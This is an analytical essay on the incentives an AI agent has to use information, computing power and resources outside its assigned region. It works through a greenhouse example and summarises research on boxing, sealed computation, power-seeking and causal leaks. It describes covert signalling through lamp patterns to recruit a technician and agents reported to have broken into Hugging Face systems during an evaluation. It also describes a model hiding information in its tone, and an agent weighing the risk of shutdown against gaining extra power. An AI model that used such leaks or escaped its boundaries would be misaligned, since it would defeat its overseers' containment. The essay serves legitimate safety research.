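An agent may need to observe something to recover information it has forgotten. Suppose the greenhouse agent reads the soil record on day 1, when it sets the lamps, but doesn't remember it on day 3, when it chooses the fertiliser. If two lamp settings are equally good for the plants, it can use the brighter one for the first soil type and the dimmer one for the second. On day 3 it can then tell the soil type from the lamps, so observing them is worth 20 kg. Carey and colleagues analyse a similar case in a small diagram, where the agent observes a coin flip before its first decision,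 then has to match the coin with its second decision after observing only the first.

No complete criterion exists for forgetful agents. An older test by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim can show that some observations are useless to them, but only when several conditions hold. The 2024 paper proves that one of these conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. If that condition fails for every observation in a diagram, and the simpler tests don't rule any of them out, each observation is valuable in some model. Whether the other conditions are necessary remains open. One obstacle is that an agent can sometimes split a piece of information across two intermediate decisions and recover it later by combining them.

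A designer who wants to keep an agent from knowing something may need to do more than delete it from the agent's memory. Deleting the soil record removes one arrow, but the agent may have left the same information in the lamps, the watering or any other part of the greenhouse that it can observe later.

### Withholding information

The simplest response is to block outside information. If no telephone line connects the greenhouse to the laboratory, and the agent has no other way to get the record, it has no control incentive on the delivery, but it also harvests an average of 80 kg instead of 100 kg.

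The record would still be worth 20 kg to the agent, so any route to it that the designer overlooked would be worth finding. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that when a diagram only approximates reality, an agent may find a way to observe something the diagram treats as hidden, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. In a recent case, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answer keys.

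Withholding one observation can also make another more valuable. Everitt and colleagues show this with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their model, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grades. Adding race to the predictor's inputs improves its predictions only if the university withholds the school, which it might do to make the predictor fairer. The laboratory's record is worthless to a greenhouse agent that has its own perfect soil test, but becomes worth 20 kg if someone removes the test.

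This suggests the opposite approach of putting the useful information inside from the start. A soil sensor that is right 80% of the time would raise the expected crop to 92 kg and reduce the value of the outside record to 8 kg. A copy of the record, left in the greenhouse before day 1, would reduce that value to zero. But the designer has to anticipate what the agent will need, and the wrong information can make matters worse. For example, a copy of the coded entry would give the agent a reason to look for the key.

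### Fixing what the agent may observe

A designer who can't supply everything in advance could fix a schedule of observations. For example, the laboratory might send a bulletin every morning, whose contents people chose before day 1. The bulletin would affect the crop through the agent's decisions, so full closure would fail. But control closure could still hold, because nothing the agent did would affect the bulletin. As with the weather, the agent would like to improve the bulletin but couldn't.

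This works only if the agent has no influence over the bulletin, so the staff can't choose each day's data after reading the agent's growth reports. A fixed schedule also can't answer questions that nobody foresaw. If the leaves turn yellow on day 12, the agent has to manage with whatever the bulletin contains.

### Allowing harmless queries

It may be better to let the agent ask for a soil record. The request does little harm, and if the laboratory always answers in time, the agent can expect 100 kg and would gain nothing by breaking into the laboratory's files. The agent still has a control incentive on the channel, because it would lose up to 20 kg if the channel failed before the record arrived. But it has reason to go beyond an ordinary request only if someone refuses the request or threatens the channel.

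Whether a query is harmless also depends on who answers it. Suppose the laboratory uses an AI system that earns reward when its predictions come true, and the agent asks it whether the crop will survive. If the system predicts that the crop will die, the agent may stop watering it, and the prediction comes true. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy proposed by Stuart Armstrong, called a counterfactual oracle. A coin flip decides whether people read the answer and the system gets no reward for accuracy, or nobody reads it until the outcome is known and the system earns reward for being right. The system is therefore rewarded only for answers that could not have influenced the outcome.

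Some outside information can also make an agent more willing to accept guidance. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* applies its test to an AI that receives suggested actions from a person who knows more about the reward than it does. The suggestions can have positive value of information, so the AI can have a reason to take them into account. The greenhouse agent might do better by listening to a technician who has seen mildew before, but only while the technician knows something useful that the agent can't observe itself.

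## Outside computing power and other resources

The greenhouse agent would learn a fact about the world from the soil record. Rented computers would only help it work out what follows from facts it already has, but this can be just as useful to it.

### Why the standard diagrams miss the incentive

Suppose the agent has a perfect model of its plants and lamps and can choose from millions of lighting schedules. One schedule in a thousand yields 100 kg of crop, and all the others yield 80 kg. The simplest diagram has a single arrow, from the choice of schedule to the crop. Everitt and colleagues define control incentives in terms of optimal policies, and an optimal policy here uses a schedule that yields 100 kg. The agent therefore gains nothing from a computer outside the greenhouse.

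Value of information doesn't capture the incentive either. The model determines which schedules are excellent, so by the usual definition an agent that knows the model gains nothing from reading a list of them. A real agent without the list might have to guess, but the definitions assume that an agent finds its best policy instantly and without using any resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge a similar gap in their model of resource-seeking agents. They write that exact maximisation more or less requires omniscience, and suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning could reveal incentives that only such agents have, including one to acquire computing power.

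We can represent a limited agent by adding its search to the diagram. On day 1 the agent decides whether to rent a computer. On day 3 a fixed procedure simulates as many randomly chosen schedules as it has time for and applies the best one. Since the agent no longer chooses the schedule freely, we can treat the result of the search as a chance variable:

rent → computing power → best schedule found → crop

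If the procedure tries n schedules, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The agent's own computer can try 1,000 in the time available, which gives a 63% chance and an expected crop of 92.65 kg. With the rented computer it can try 2,000, which gives an 86% chance and 97.30 kg. If the agent rented the computer but its computing power stayed what it would have been without the rental, the expected crop would be 92.65 kg. The agent's control incentive on its computing power is therefore the difference, 4.65 kg.

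The utility still depends directly on the crop alone, but the path now runs through a computer outside the greenhouse, so control closure fails. The agent can also have reason to influence anything its computing power depends on, such as the network, the rental company and the technician who could unplug the cable.

This diagram still assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice on day 1. Deciding whether to rent also takes some computing, so a designer could add a variable for that, and another for deciding how long to think about it. A designer who only wants to know whether a path leads outside can stop after the first of these added variables.

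### Virtual goals and real computers

People discussed this incentive online before anyone drew it in a diagram. In 2010 a forum commenter considered an AI whose only goal is to have virtual paperclips in a simulated world. The AI could build a virtual factory and run it on virtual energy, but it would do better by gaining control of the physical world, turning the universe into a computer and copying virtual paperclips directly into memory.

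Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof.

The 2010 commenter hoped to design an AI that would not want to cheat. If it found a fault in its virtual machine that gave it access to the computer outside, it would work around the fault, rather than exploit it, to keep its answer correct. But this describes the desired behaviour without explaining how to produce it. A reply pointed out that one would still have to prove that the AI's goals were stable.

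A longer exchange followed in 2012, in the comments on Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. One commenter suggested penalizing a paperclip-making AI for the negentropy (roughly, usable energy) it used. The AI would stop once the penalty for making another paperclip exceeded the paperclip's value. Someone else asked which energy the designer would measure. If the penalty covered all energy use in the universe, the AI would have reason to take over the universe to stop anyone else from using energy. If it covered only a limited system, the AI would have reason to take energy from outside that system, or to get others to make paperclips with resources the penalty didn't cover. Similarly, a greenhouse agent penalized for each kilowatt-hour on its own meter would gain by running a cable from the building next door.

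The discussion then turned to an AI with "reduced scope", which would care about its assigned region and that region's boundaries but not about the rest. This is close to a scope-local goal. Another commenter objected that an AI whose utility function doesn't include the rest of the universe has no incentive not to replace everything out there with computing power, which it could use to improve its own region.

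The answer was to use the boundary conditions to give the AI a formal version of the rule "don't trust as valid any computations run outside of your region". The objector still thought the design very dangerous, because it gave the AI no reason to preserve anything outside its region. For example, the AI might create self-replicating nanobots and build a system to keep them from multiplying out of control inside its region but not outside it.

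The nanobots would be a side effect, which the rule about computing wasn't meant to prevent. But the rule has problems even with computing. An agent can often use an answer without trusting it. Finding an excellent schedule takes about a thousand simulations on average, but checking one takes only one. If a rented computer sent the greenhouse agent a promising schedule, the agent could confirm on its own computer that it yields 100 kg. It would be obeying the rule but would still have most of its reason to rent the computer. The agent could also obey the rule by moving more computers into the greenhouse.

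A stricter rule would forbid the agent from using any outside results, even ones it could check. The forum post *Sealed computation* describes a way to enforce a similar rule through engineering rather than through the AI's goals. "Inward sealing" is meant to guarantee that no computation outside a trusted boundary has contributed to a program's output. A sealed greenhouse computer could not receive the promising schedule, but it also could not receive a warning about mildew from the technician, because a person's advice is the result of computation outside the boundary too.

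### A program that gains nothing from extra resources

Armstrong (2015), in *How the virtual AI controls itself*, tried to define the task so that the AI would refuse outside resources. The AI has to find an input that makes expected utility in a virtual world exceed a fixed threshold. In a greenhouse version, the virtual world would be a fixed model of the plants, the input would be a lighting schedule, and the threshold might be an expected crop of 95 kg.

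The program doesn't simply look for a schedule that scores above 95 kg. It looks for a schedule that makes this statement true:

*Program P returns this schedule, and the schedule's expected crop is above 95 kg.*

P stands for a complete specification of a program, including the virtual machine it runs on and the amount of memory it has. Armstrong lets P be Q, the program that is doing the search, so the AI looks for a schedule that Q itself would return. If Q can't find one, it returns nothing.

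Normally it might be hard for a program to prove what it will return. But Q can first prove that the whole statement will be true if Q shows that a schedule is good enough. Then it only has to find a good schedule.

Suppose someone offers the AI more memory. Q's specification includes its original amount of memory, so a program with more memory is no longer Q. That program may find a good schedule more easily, but it can't use the shortcut to conclude that Q would return that schedule. Changing the virtual world doesn't help either, because the statement refers to the original world.

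Armstrong concludes that the program seems to reject small offers of extra resources and be indifferent to large ones. He doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a program with slightly more memory loses the shortcut and gains little. One with vastly more memory could simulate Q from start to finish and return the same output, so it would do as well as Q but no better.

This is cleverer than the rule against trusting outside computations, because the AI can't get around it by checking an outside answer. If a rented computer found an excellent schedule, the AI would still have to show that Q returns that schedule. But the specification must cover every resource that could help. If it covered memory but not speed, a faster processor could run the same program, with the same shortcut, and finish sooner.

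The design is also only a sketch. Armstrong writes that the "magic-super-intelligence-stuff" happens in finding a schedule and estimating its expected utility. As with his abstract room, the argument fails if the program can choose real actions to help its search succeed.

### Resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Energy and matter are easier to represent in a diagram than thinking, because even an ideal planner can run out of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that such a planner will take useful resources from a region it is indifferent to. In their model, each region changes only in response to its own state and the agent's actions there. No region directly affects another, so the regions might look closed. But the agent has a common pool of resources, and what it can do in one region depends on what it has collected in the others. For a greenhouse agent that could harvest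 energy from a neighbour's field, the path would be:

action in the field → energy → lamps → crop

Resources in the model don't have to be physical. A technology can count as a resource that makes new actions available, and so can whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region.

The results depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may require some resources at the start but later returns them. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If the agent is indifferent to the field and a cheap lunch is available there that uses only spare resources, at least one optimal strategy includes that cheap lunch. This is weaker than the theorem that *every* optimal strategy takes the resources, because another optimal strategy may leave the field alone.

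A small concern for the field doesn't necessarily protect it. Suppose the designer adds a term to the greenhouse agent's utility that makes an undamaged field worth 3 kg of crop. If energy from the field would increase the harvest by 5 kg, every optimal strategy still takes the energy. A further theorem shows that this happens whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose by changing the region.

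Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to humanity. The Earth's surface receives about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre each day, and living matter stores about ten times that amount on an average square metre of land. An agent could take this energy as well as the far larger amount in space, so the abundance of energy in space isn't enough reason to expect powerful AI systems to leave people alone, as some writers do. One would also have to argue that the Earth's resources aren't worth the effort of collecting them. Under the model, an agent would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

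The Earth could also escape if the agent had no use for more resources, a possibility that matters for local goals. The paper says that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever doing so yields a net gain in resources, but the theorem also requires those resources to improve the outcome somewhere else.

The toy universe of bits, where the agent burns bits for the energy to turn zeros elsewhere into ones, shows the difference. The proof that the agent burns nearly every bit in the region it is indifferent to requires the other regions to contain at least as many zeros as that region has bits. If the agent instead cares about a small region with ten zeros, and the region outside has a million bits, it needs to burn only ten of them. Burning more cannot increase its utility, so some optimal strategies leave the other 999,990 alone, while others burn them all because the agent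 has no reason to spare them.

The greenhouse can also use only a limited amount of energy. Its lamps use 16 kilowatt-hours a day. If each square metre receives 10 million joules of sunlight a day, solar panels that convert a fifth of it into electricity would need to cover about 29 square metres. The agent might want somewhat more panels for cloudy weather, but a thousand square kilometres of them would hardly improve the crop.

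### How quickly extra computing loses its value

The value of computing power can also level off. In the search for a lighting schedule, each doubling is worth less than the one before:

| Schedules the agent can already try | Chance of finding an excellent one | Gain from doubling the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.65 kg |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 2.34 kg |
| 4,000 | 98.2% | 0.36 kg |
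| 8,000 | 99.97% | 7 g |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.9 g |

Beyond 10,000 schedules, doubling the number adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the chance of success. A designer could therefore remove nearly all the incentive by giving the agent a computer ten times as powerful from the start. But the agent could also use this computer to plan other things, including ways to influence the grid operator.

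An agent with a local goal always has at least a small incentive to acquire outside resources. The forum post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* describes a classic argument based on this fact, in which an agent that cares only about one house will always want more power because more power always makes the house a little safer. The post rejects that conclusion, arguing that an agent can maximise a utility function without "eating the world".

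Both sides have a point, since the outcome depends on the downsides of getting extra power. If there were none, the greenhouse agent would take a second computer to gain just 0.9 g of crop. But suppose the attempt might lead the technician to shut the agent down, which would leave 60 kg of crop. An agent that can try only 1,000 schedules would accept a risk of shutdown of up to about 12%, while one that can already try 10,000 would accept no more than about 1 in 44,000. A modest chance of getting caught would therefore deter the second agent but not the first. The second agent would still make the attempt if it were skilled enough to bring the risk below that limit.

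Returns also don't always fall this quickly. If only one plan in a billion works, an agent that can try a million plans has a 0.1% chance of success, and doubling its computing power almost exactly doubles that chance. Further doublings have negligible value only once the agent can try about ten billion plans. The search is a million times harder than before, even though the goal may be just as local.

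Alternatively, there may always be better plans to find. Suppose the amount by which schedules' yields exceed 80 kg follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 kg, so very high yields are rare but always possible. The best yield among n schedules then rises by about 1.4 kg each time n doubles, however large n is. Plants can't grow without limit, so in a greenhouse these gains must eventually stop. They could continue much longer for a task such as proving theorems or predicting share prices.

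### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk often conflate three claims. The first is that some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that they are likely to do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the main arguments for it don't establish it.

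An agent may not pursue something useful to it, because it may also care about other things. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. But the greenhouse agent's utility function includes only the crop, so nothing in its goal weighs against taking someone else's computer. A strictly local goal leaves out the concern for others that keeps most people from pursuing useful things by any means. The greenhouse agent is limited only by the falling value of extra resources and by what it would have to use up or risk to get them.

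Thorstad also doubts that designers would produce an agent with such a narrow outlook by accident. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise limits that its instructions leave out, but a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has a task and the means to carry it out. And if a model refuses because it cares about people everywhere, the protection comes from that wider concern and not from a local goal.

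The main formal result Thorstad criticizes is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that when one choice leaves an agent with more options than another, the choice with more options is better under most ways of assigning rewards to the possible states. Shutdown leaves only one option, so avoiding it is better under most such assignments. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't establish this.

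He also questions what we can learn by counting reward functions. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, then by the same count most reward functions would favour entering the network and never leaving. Most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it dangerous, but that doesn't show that training could easily have produced one of them. We know the greenhouse agent's actual goal, so we can calculate what more computing power would be worth to it without counting possible goals.

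Tarsney defends a more modest version of the claim that power is useful, defining an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. An all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, might expand this range in every direction. Whatever the agent would have done without the resource, it could then shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney proves that every agent that maximises expected utility will choose such an expansion if it loses nothing by doing so, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. The greenhouse agent prefers some crop weights to others, so the result applies to it even though its goal is local.

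The theorem doesn't determine how much the agent gains, which might be 4.65 kg or 0.9 g. Tarsney adds that real choices rarely expand an agent's power in every respect, because they usually close off some possibilities while opening others. One then often can't predict an agent's choice without knowing more about its goal. Suppose the greenhouse agent can have either a backup battery, which prevents the worst harvests, or a faster computer, which makes a record harvest more likely. An agent satisfied with any ordinary crop will prefer the battery, while one that values only a record will prefer the computer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

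An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless seeking it would require large sacrifices or they can already expect to do very well without it. A greenhouse agent with reliable electricity that can try 10,000 schedules on its own computer can already expect to do very well, but an agent searching for one plan in a billion can't, even if its goal concerns the same greenhouse.

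## Weak causal links and strong optimisers

A causal diagram uses the same kind of arrow for a phone call that adds 7.2 kg to the expected harvest and a change in lamp load that barely moves the grid's voltage. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of incentives. This matters for sealed regions because no seal is perfect. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online article on AI alignment, points out that everything an AI does influences every quark in its future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal from the action could reach. A detailed enough diagram of almost any greenhouse will therefore contain a path that goes out through the wall and comes back. The designer needs to know how much the agent could gain from that path.

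### Measuring a leak

A leak is a causal path that crosses the boundary of a region treated as closed. We can define its strength as the utility the agent loses if we cut every path from the agent's decision through the outside. To cut the paths, we hold the outside at what it would have been under a default action, then let the agent choose its best policy again.

If the default is not to call the grid operator, the leak has a strength of 7.2 kg, the same as the control incentive on the power. The two numbers differ if the call also interrupts the watering. If the interruption loses 1 kg of crop, the strength falls to 6.2 kg, and if it loses 10 kg, the strength falls to zero, because the agent then doesn't call whether or not the paths are open. The control incentive is 7.2 kg in all three cases, so strength is the better guide to whether an agent will use a leak.

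### A bound on what the agent can gain

A designer who can't predict how an agent would use a leak may still be able to limit what the agent gains from it. This requires a measure of how far outside events can shift the probabilities of inside events. One such measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two distributions over whether the power stays on give it probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, the distance between them is 0.09.

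Take a scope-local goal and any policy. Let P be the distribution of the inside variables when the agent follows that policy in the real world, and let Q be their distribution when it follows the same policy but the outside stays at its default. Suppose the distance between P and Q is at most ε for every policy the agent could follow, and the utility U always lies between m and M. Then

leak strength ≤ ε × (M − m)

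To prove this, write the difference in expected utility between P and Q as a sum over all inside outcomes x:

Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) × (U(x) − m)

Subtracting m doesn't change the sum, because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. Outcomes that are less likely under P than under Q contribute zero or less. Each of the others contributes at most (P(x) − Q(x)) × (M − m), and their differences P(x) − Q(x) add up to the total variation distance, which is at most ε. So no policy gains more than ε × (M − m) from the leak. If someone cuts the leak, the agent can keep the policy that was best while the leak was open and lose at most this amount, or switch to a better one and lose less.

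In the greenhouse, the call shifts the distribution by 0.09 and the crop ranges from 20 to 100 kg, so the bound is 0.09 × 80 = 7.2 kg. The leak reaches this bound because the call turns the worst outcome into the best one in nine cases out of a hundred. If the call only turned 95 kg into 100 kg in those cases, the leak would be worth 0.45 kg.

The bound is useless if utility has no upper limit, because a shift of one in a billion could then be worth any amount. A designer can fix this by giving no credit for crop beyond 100 kg. Measuring the crop in tonnes instead doesn't help, because it makes both the bound and the utility lost by using the leak a thousand times smaller.

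Small shifts can also accumulate. Suppose a leak can shift the events of each hour by at most 0.1%, whatever happened earlier. Over the month's 720 hours, the total shift can reach 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51%, which raises the bound to 41 kg.

### The largest shift, not the usual one

ε has to cover every policy the agent could follow. A designer who watches the greenhouse in operation sees only the shifts caused by the agent's actions so far, which may be far smaller than ε.

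Suppose the technician can see the lamps from the road. The agent can turn them on or off each minute for 40 minutes, which allows about 1.1 trillion patterns. Exactly one of these is a request, in a code the technician knows, to have the spare line ready. If the technician obeys, the leak is worth 7.2 kg. But the average shift over all the patterns is less than one in ten trillion, and a designer who tried a million patterns at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding the request.

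Any agent that controls the lamps could produce this pattern, but only one that knows or can work out the code will find it. A more capable agent can therefore have more influence through the same glass wall, and tests on a weaker agent can make the wall look safer than it is.

An exchange in *The Friendly AI Game*, a forum thread where people proposed goals for an AI and others looked for ways those goals could go wrong, shows the same difference between accidents and deliberate search. One participant imagined an AI in a simulated universe that discovers the real one because a cosmic ray corrupts the simulation. Another replied that engineers could compute each cell of the simulation several times and halt if the results disagreed. If a ray corrupts a cell with probability one in a million, and errors in separate copies are independent, the chance that two copies contain the same error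 is at most one in a trillion. But a fault in the program itself would produce the same wrong result in every copy, and an AI searching for a way out would look for that kind of fault.

### When a small gain is worth taking

An agent will not use a leak if the penalty for using it exceeds the gain. The bound implies that no optimal policy uses the outside if every use carries a penalty greater than ε × (M − m). In the greenhouse, a penalty of 8 kg of crop for each call would be enough to stop the calls.

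However, the designer can penalise only channels that someone has thought of, and the agent can use many leaks without losing anything. It has to switch the lamps on and off anyway, and if two patterns are equally good for the plants, it loses no crop by choosing the one that sends a message. If a pure maximiser faces no penalty or loss, it will take any gain, even 80 milligrams of crop.

The bound also limits only the agent's gain, not other people's losses. If blacking out a nearby town would add 80 milligrams to the expected crop with no downside for the agent, its best policy is to do so.

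### Circuits that used links nobody had designed

Experiments with evolved electronics show that optimisers can find causal links missing from their designers' diagrams. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. Thompson allowed it a 10 × 10 block of cells but no clock or outside components. This made the task hard, because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds and the tones are some 100,000 times slower.

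The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit. It loaded each circuit onto the real chip, measured how well the circuit told the tones apart, and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

To find which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wired path to the output and discarded the cells without one, which is essentially the path criterion applied to a wiring diagram. This left about half the cells and wires. He then fixed cells' outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested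 that such cells might act through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The wiring diagram showed the wires correctly but omitted some of the circuit's causal links.

Weak links also added up. Fixing certain cells in one corner individually had too little effect for the automatic test to detect, but fixing them all together made a noticeable difference.

Links like these can be fragile. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved but made errors outside it. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the previous best circuit did about 7% worse. But another member of the population was already within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Disrupting an accidental link may therefore only briefly delay an optimiser that can keep searching.

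All of Thompson's links were within one chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that used things elsewhere in the laboratory. Layzell wanted an oscillator that would produce a 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. Because random circuits almost never oscillate, the scoring also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

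Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough to pass as an oscillation during the two milliseconds of measurement. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits had relied on the oscilloscope measuring them for a path to ground, and they failed when someone unplugged it. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

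The radio shows that an optimiser can exploit an inward leak. That leak broke full closure, but the circuits had no apparent influence on the computers, so it isn't evidence that control closure failed. The oscilloscope case is closer to the loops that concern a designer of local goals, because current left the circuit, passed through an outside instrument and affected how the circuit behaved.

The algorithm produced these circuits without planning. It tried variants on real hardware and kept whatever scored well, so it could exploit links that nobody had modelled. A planner can deliberately use a link only if it knows or suspects that the link exists. Bird and Layzell add that a simulation can't reproduce this trial and error, because the experimenter decides in advance which influences exist. Training the greenhouse agent in a simulation would therefore keep it from stumbling on a real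 leak that the simulation left out, but a capable agent could still work out that such a leak might exist.

A recent counterpart is the loan-office experiment in *MONA* (2025), where a language model learned to signal nationality through its tone. Someone reading text from an untrained model would have had little reason to expect that tone could carry so much information.

### Whether tiny influences grow or wash out

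Engineers can shield a circuit from radio waves, but they can't stop a greenhouse from very slightly disturbing the air around it. *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed penalising an AI for its effects on the world, and in the comments Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much such small disturbances matter. Yudkowsky objected that "Physics is just not that stable", so the effects of even one transistor firing differently will grow, however well people seal the AI's box.

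Christiano replied that these effects hardly change any probabilities. He suggested imagining that a hurricane happens if an odd number of a million events go a certain way. Changing any one event then changes whether the hurricane happens. But if even one event is a fair coin flip that nobody can predict, the chance of a hurricane is 50% whatever anyone does about the others.

This model shows how a leak's strength can depend on what the agent knows. Suppose the greenhouse has power only if an even number of events go a certain way, and the agent controls one of them. The other n events are independent coin flips, and the agent can predict each with accuracy a. By choosing its own event to suit its predictions, the agent raises the chance of power from ½ to

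½ + ½(2a − 1)ⁿ

With 80 kg of crop at stake, it gains 40(2a − 1)ⁿ kg:

| Accuracy of each prediction | 10 other events | 100 other events | 1,000 other events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4.3 kg | 8 micrograms | Practically nothing |
| 99% | 33 kg | 5.3 kg | Practically nothing |
| 99.9% | 39 kg | 33 kg | 5.4 kg |

With 100 other events, an agent that predicts each one correctly 90% of the time has no practical use for the leak, while one that is right 99% of the time can gain more than 5 kg. One commenter pointed out that even slight information about each of the other events is enough to make the agent's choice matter. Christiano answered that the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of events the agent can't predict almost perfectly, and he saw little point in distinguishing one part in 2 to the power of a billion from zero.

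The commenter also objected that the 50% only reflects people's ignorance, because in the actual world the sneeze either leads to the hurricane or doesn't. Both claims can be true. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, criticises Barry Loewer for writing that a butterfly's flap can change the *probability* of a storm. On this view, whether a storm occurs can depend on the flap while its probability does not. *Does butterfly affect?* makes a similar point by comparing all the ways the weather might develop with and without the butterfly. If the system constantly receives small random disturbances, adding another typically makes no difference that stands out from the rest.

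It isn't even certain that such small disturbances grow into storms. In *Butterfly effects*, a letter to a physics magazine, Pielke and Shen call one version of the effect "not at all plausible for the real atmosphere". Palmer (2024), in a reply of the same title, says nobody has rigorously proved or disproved it, and that recent work on turbulence suggests large weather patterns may be sensitive even to the motions of single molecules.

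Christiano's measure is the relevant one for an agent's incentives. An agent gains nothing from a disturbance that leaves its chances unchanged, as with Elga's moon rock. The greenhouse agent therefore cannot usefully steer distant weather with the warmth of its lamps unless it can predict the atmosphere in extraordinary detail. People have failed to do so, but their failure is only a rough guide to what a better forecaster could achieve. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that performing as well as possible in a chaotic system can still take a lot of skill.

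Christiano's argument also doesn't cover influences the agent can predict. The same commenter imagined asking a boxed AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The answer "yes" proves a theorem, which leads researchers to new physics and then to a new energy technology, and the AI foresees all of this. Yudkowsky thought one predictable case like this was enough to show that small outputs don't always have negligible effects. He would have used an example in which the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner.

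Christiano responded with a narrower design. It counts only effects within the first hour and destroys everything in the box except the answer, which people read later. Yudkowsky asked whether its safety came simply from the short horizon, the limited output and the destroyed computer. Christiano replied that the design was just a formal version of "stay in the box", and that he had only wanted to show butterfly effects were no objection to it. Such a design is safe for much the same reason as the sealed room, where effects on the outside come too late to matter to the agent.

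In the greenhouse, this usually makes turbulent air a much weaker leak than the technician, even if the physical signals are equally small. The agent can predict that a worrying report will bring the technician to the door, but it can't predict which storm a warm draught will cause.

### How information limits control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on what a controller can achieve with a given amount of information. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, in bits, so a fair coin flip has one bit. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system's state, and a closed-loop controller observes it first. Their theorem is

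reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + information gathered

where the reductions are in entropy. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1 and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that doesn't observe the state achieves nothing, because the state is just as uncertain after a flip. With one bit of information about the state, it can always produce the one it wants. Christiano's hurricane has the same form. The agent needs only one bit, whether the number of other events is odd or even, but it has to know about all of them to work that out.

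Touchette and Lloyd also apply the theorem to a simple chaotic system, in which small differences grow at every step. If every available action leaves the system chaotic, a controller that doesn't know the system's state only disturbs it. To hold the system in place, the controller has to gather at least as many bits per step as the growing differences add to its uncertainty. For example, if uncertainty about some outside quantity doubles every two days, controlling that quantity takes at least half a bit of new information per day, and the atmosphere contains an enormous number of such quantities.

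A designer can therefore weaken an agent's control over a chaotic environment by limiting what it can observe. But some actions work without observation. Cutting a cable turns off the power whatever state the grid was in, which under the theorem is an entropy reduction available without information. Entropy also doesn't measure value. One bit about whether the technician is willing to help could be worth many more kilograms of crop than a million bits about ripples on a pond.

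Information theory can also help with the problem that ε depends on the agent's ingenuity. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, whatever code the sender uses, so it already allows for an agent that has found the best code. Suppose everything the agent can achieve through the outside reaches the greenhouse as a signal, such as the voltage at the socket, and the route from the agent's policy to that signal has a capacity of C bits for the whole month. Standard inequalities then imply that switching from one policy to another shifts the distribution of the signal by at most

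√(2C ln 2)

A capacity of a thousandth of a bit allows a shift of up to 0.037. If the signal is the only way the outside affects the crop, and other influences on the crop are independent of it, the agent can gain at most about 3 kg. A capacity of a millionth of a bit reduces this limit to 94 grams. The limit is proportional to the square root of the capacity, so dividing the capacity by a thousand divides the limit by only about 32. The designer also has to estimate the capacity of the whole route, including any people on it, and can't do so for a route that nobody has noticed.

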